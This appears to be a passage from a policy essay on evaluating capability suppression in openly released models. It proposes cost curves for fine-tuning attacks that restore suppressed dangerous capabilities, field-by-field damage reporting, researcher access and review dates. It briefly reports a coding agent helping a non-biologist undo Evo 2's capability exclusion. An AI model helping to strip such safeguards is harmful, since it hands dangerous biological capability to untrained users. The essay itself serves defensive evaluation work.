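$$R(b) = \max_{\mathcal{A}}\; K(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) \quad \text{where } \text{cost}(\mathcal{A}) \le b \ \text{ and } \ U(\mathcal{A}(\theta)) \ge 0.9\,U(\theta)$$

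Here $\theta$ is the released model, $\mathcal{A}$ is one of the attacks tested, $K$ is the score on the dangerous capability, and $U$ is general usefulness. The second condition excludes attacks that ruin the model, using the same 10 percent margin as *TamperBench*. A curve is more informative than a single price because it shows whether $50 restores nearly all of the dangerous capability or only a little. Developers should also publish separate curves for attackers who have the dangerous data and attackers who have only harmless text.

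Some people will object that attackers could use such a curve to work out which attacks are within their means. Maiwald and colleagues faced this problem and published their costs, but withheld the trained weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code. This showed defenders that the safeguard was weak while giving attackers little practical help.

The developer should also publish the damage on adjacent questions, since general benchmarks can miss it. People in the affected fields should write the questions, and the developer shouldn't use them to tune the method. Each field should have its own figure, because an average could hide a severe loss in HIV research. The developer should also compare the model with a version that differs only in the suppression. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that capability control causes most of the performance loss from safety training, but note that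 developers usually mix the two, so the source of a loss is hard to identify. For a pretraining filter, the comparison would require a second expensive training run, so a developer may have to make it on smaller models.

The developer should set the largest loss it will accept before seeing any of these results. It might promise that no adjacent field will lose more than 10 percentage points. If it waits until it has paid for an expensive training run, it will be tempted to accept whatever damage resulted. Small trial models can help in choosing the limit, but the damage may be milder in them than in the full-sized model. In the protein study, filtering clearly worsened predictions of mutation effects in viral proteins only in models with at least 650 million parameters. The developer should therefore leave a margin and say what it will do if the full-sized model exceeds the limit, such as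 keeping the weights private.

Researchers who need the missing knowledge should be able to get access to a fuller model. Forkast reports that Anthropic is developing a way to give researchers access to its advanced biology capabilities. Developers should publish who qualifies, how long a decision takes and how to appeal, and access should be open to small laboratories from the day of release.

Finally, the developer should set a date for reviewing the decision, perhaps a year after release and sooner if a comparable model appears. Recovery gets easier over time, and GovAI reports that a coding agent has already helped someone without a biology background undo Evo 2's exclusion. If the damage no longer protects anyone, the developer can release a fuller version. But the developer can't change the copies people already have, so if the capability turns out to be more dangerous or easier to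 recover than expected, the review can only affect the next model.
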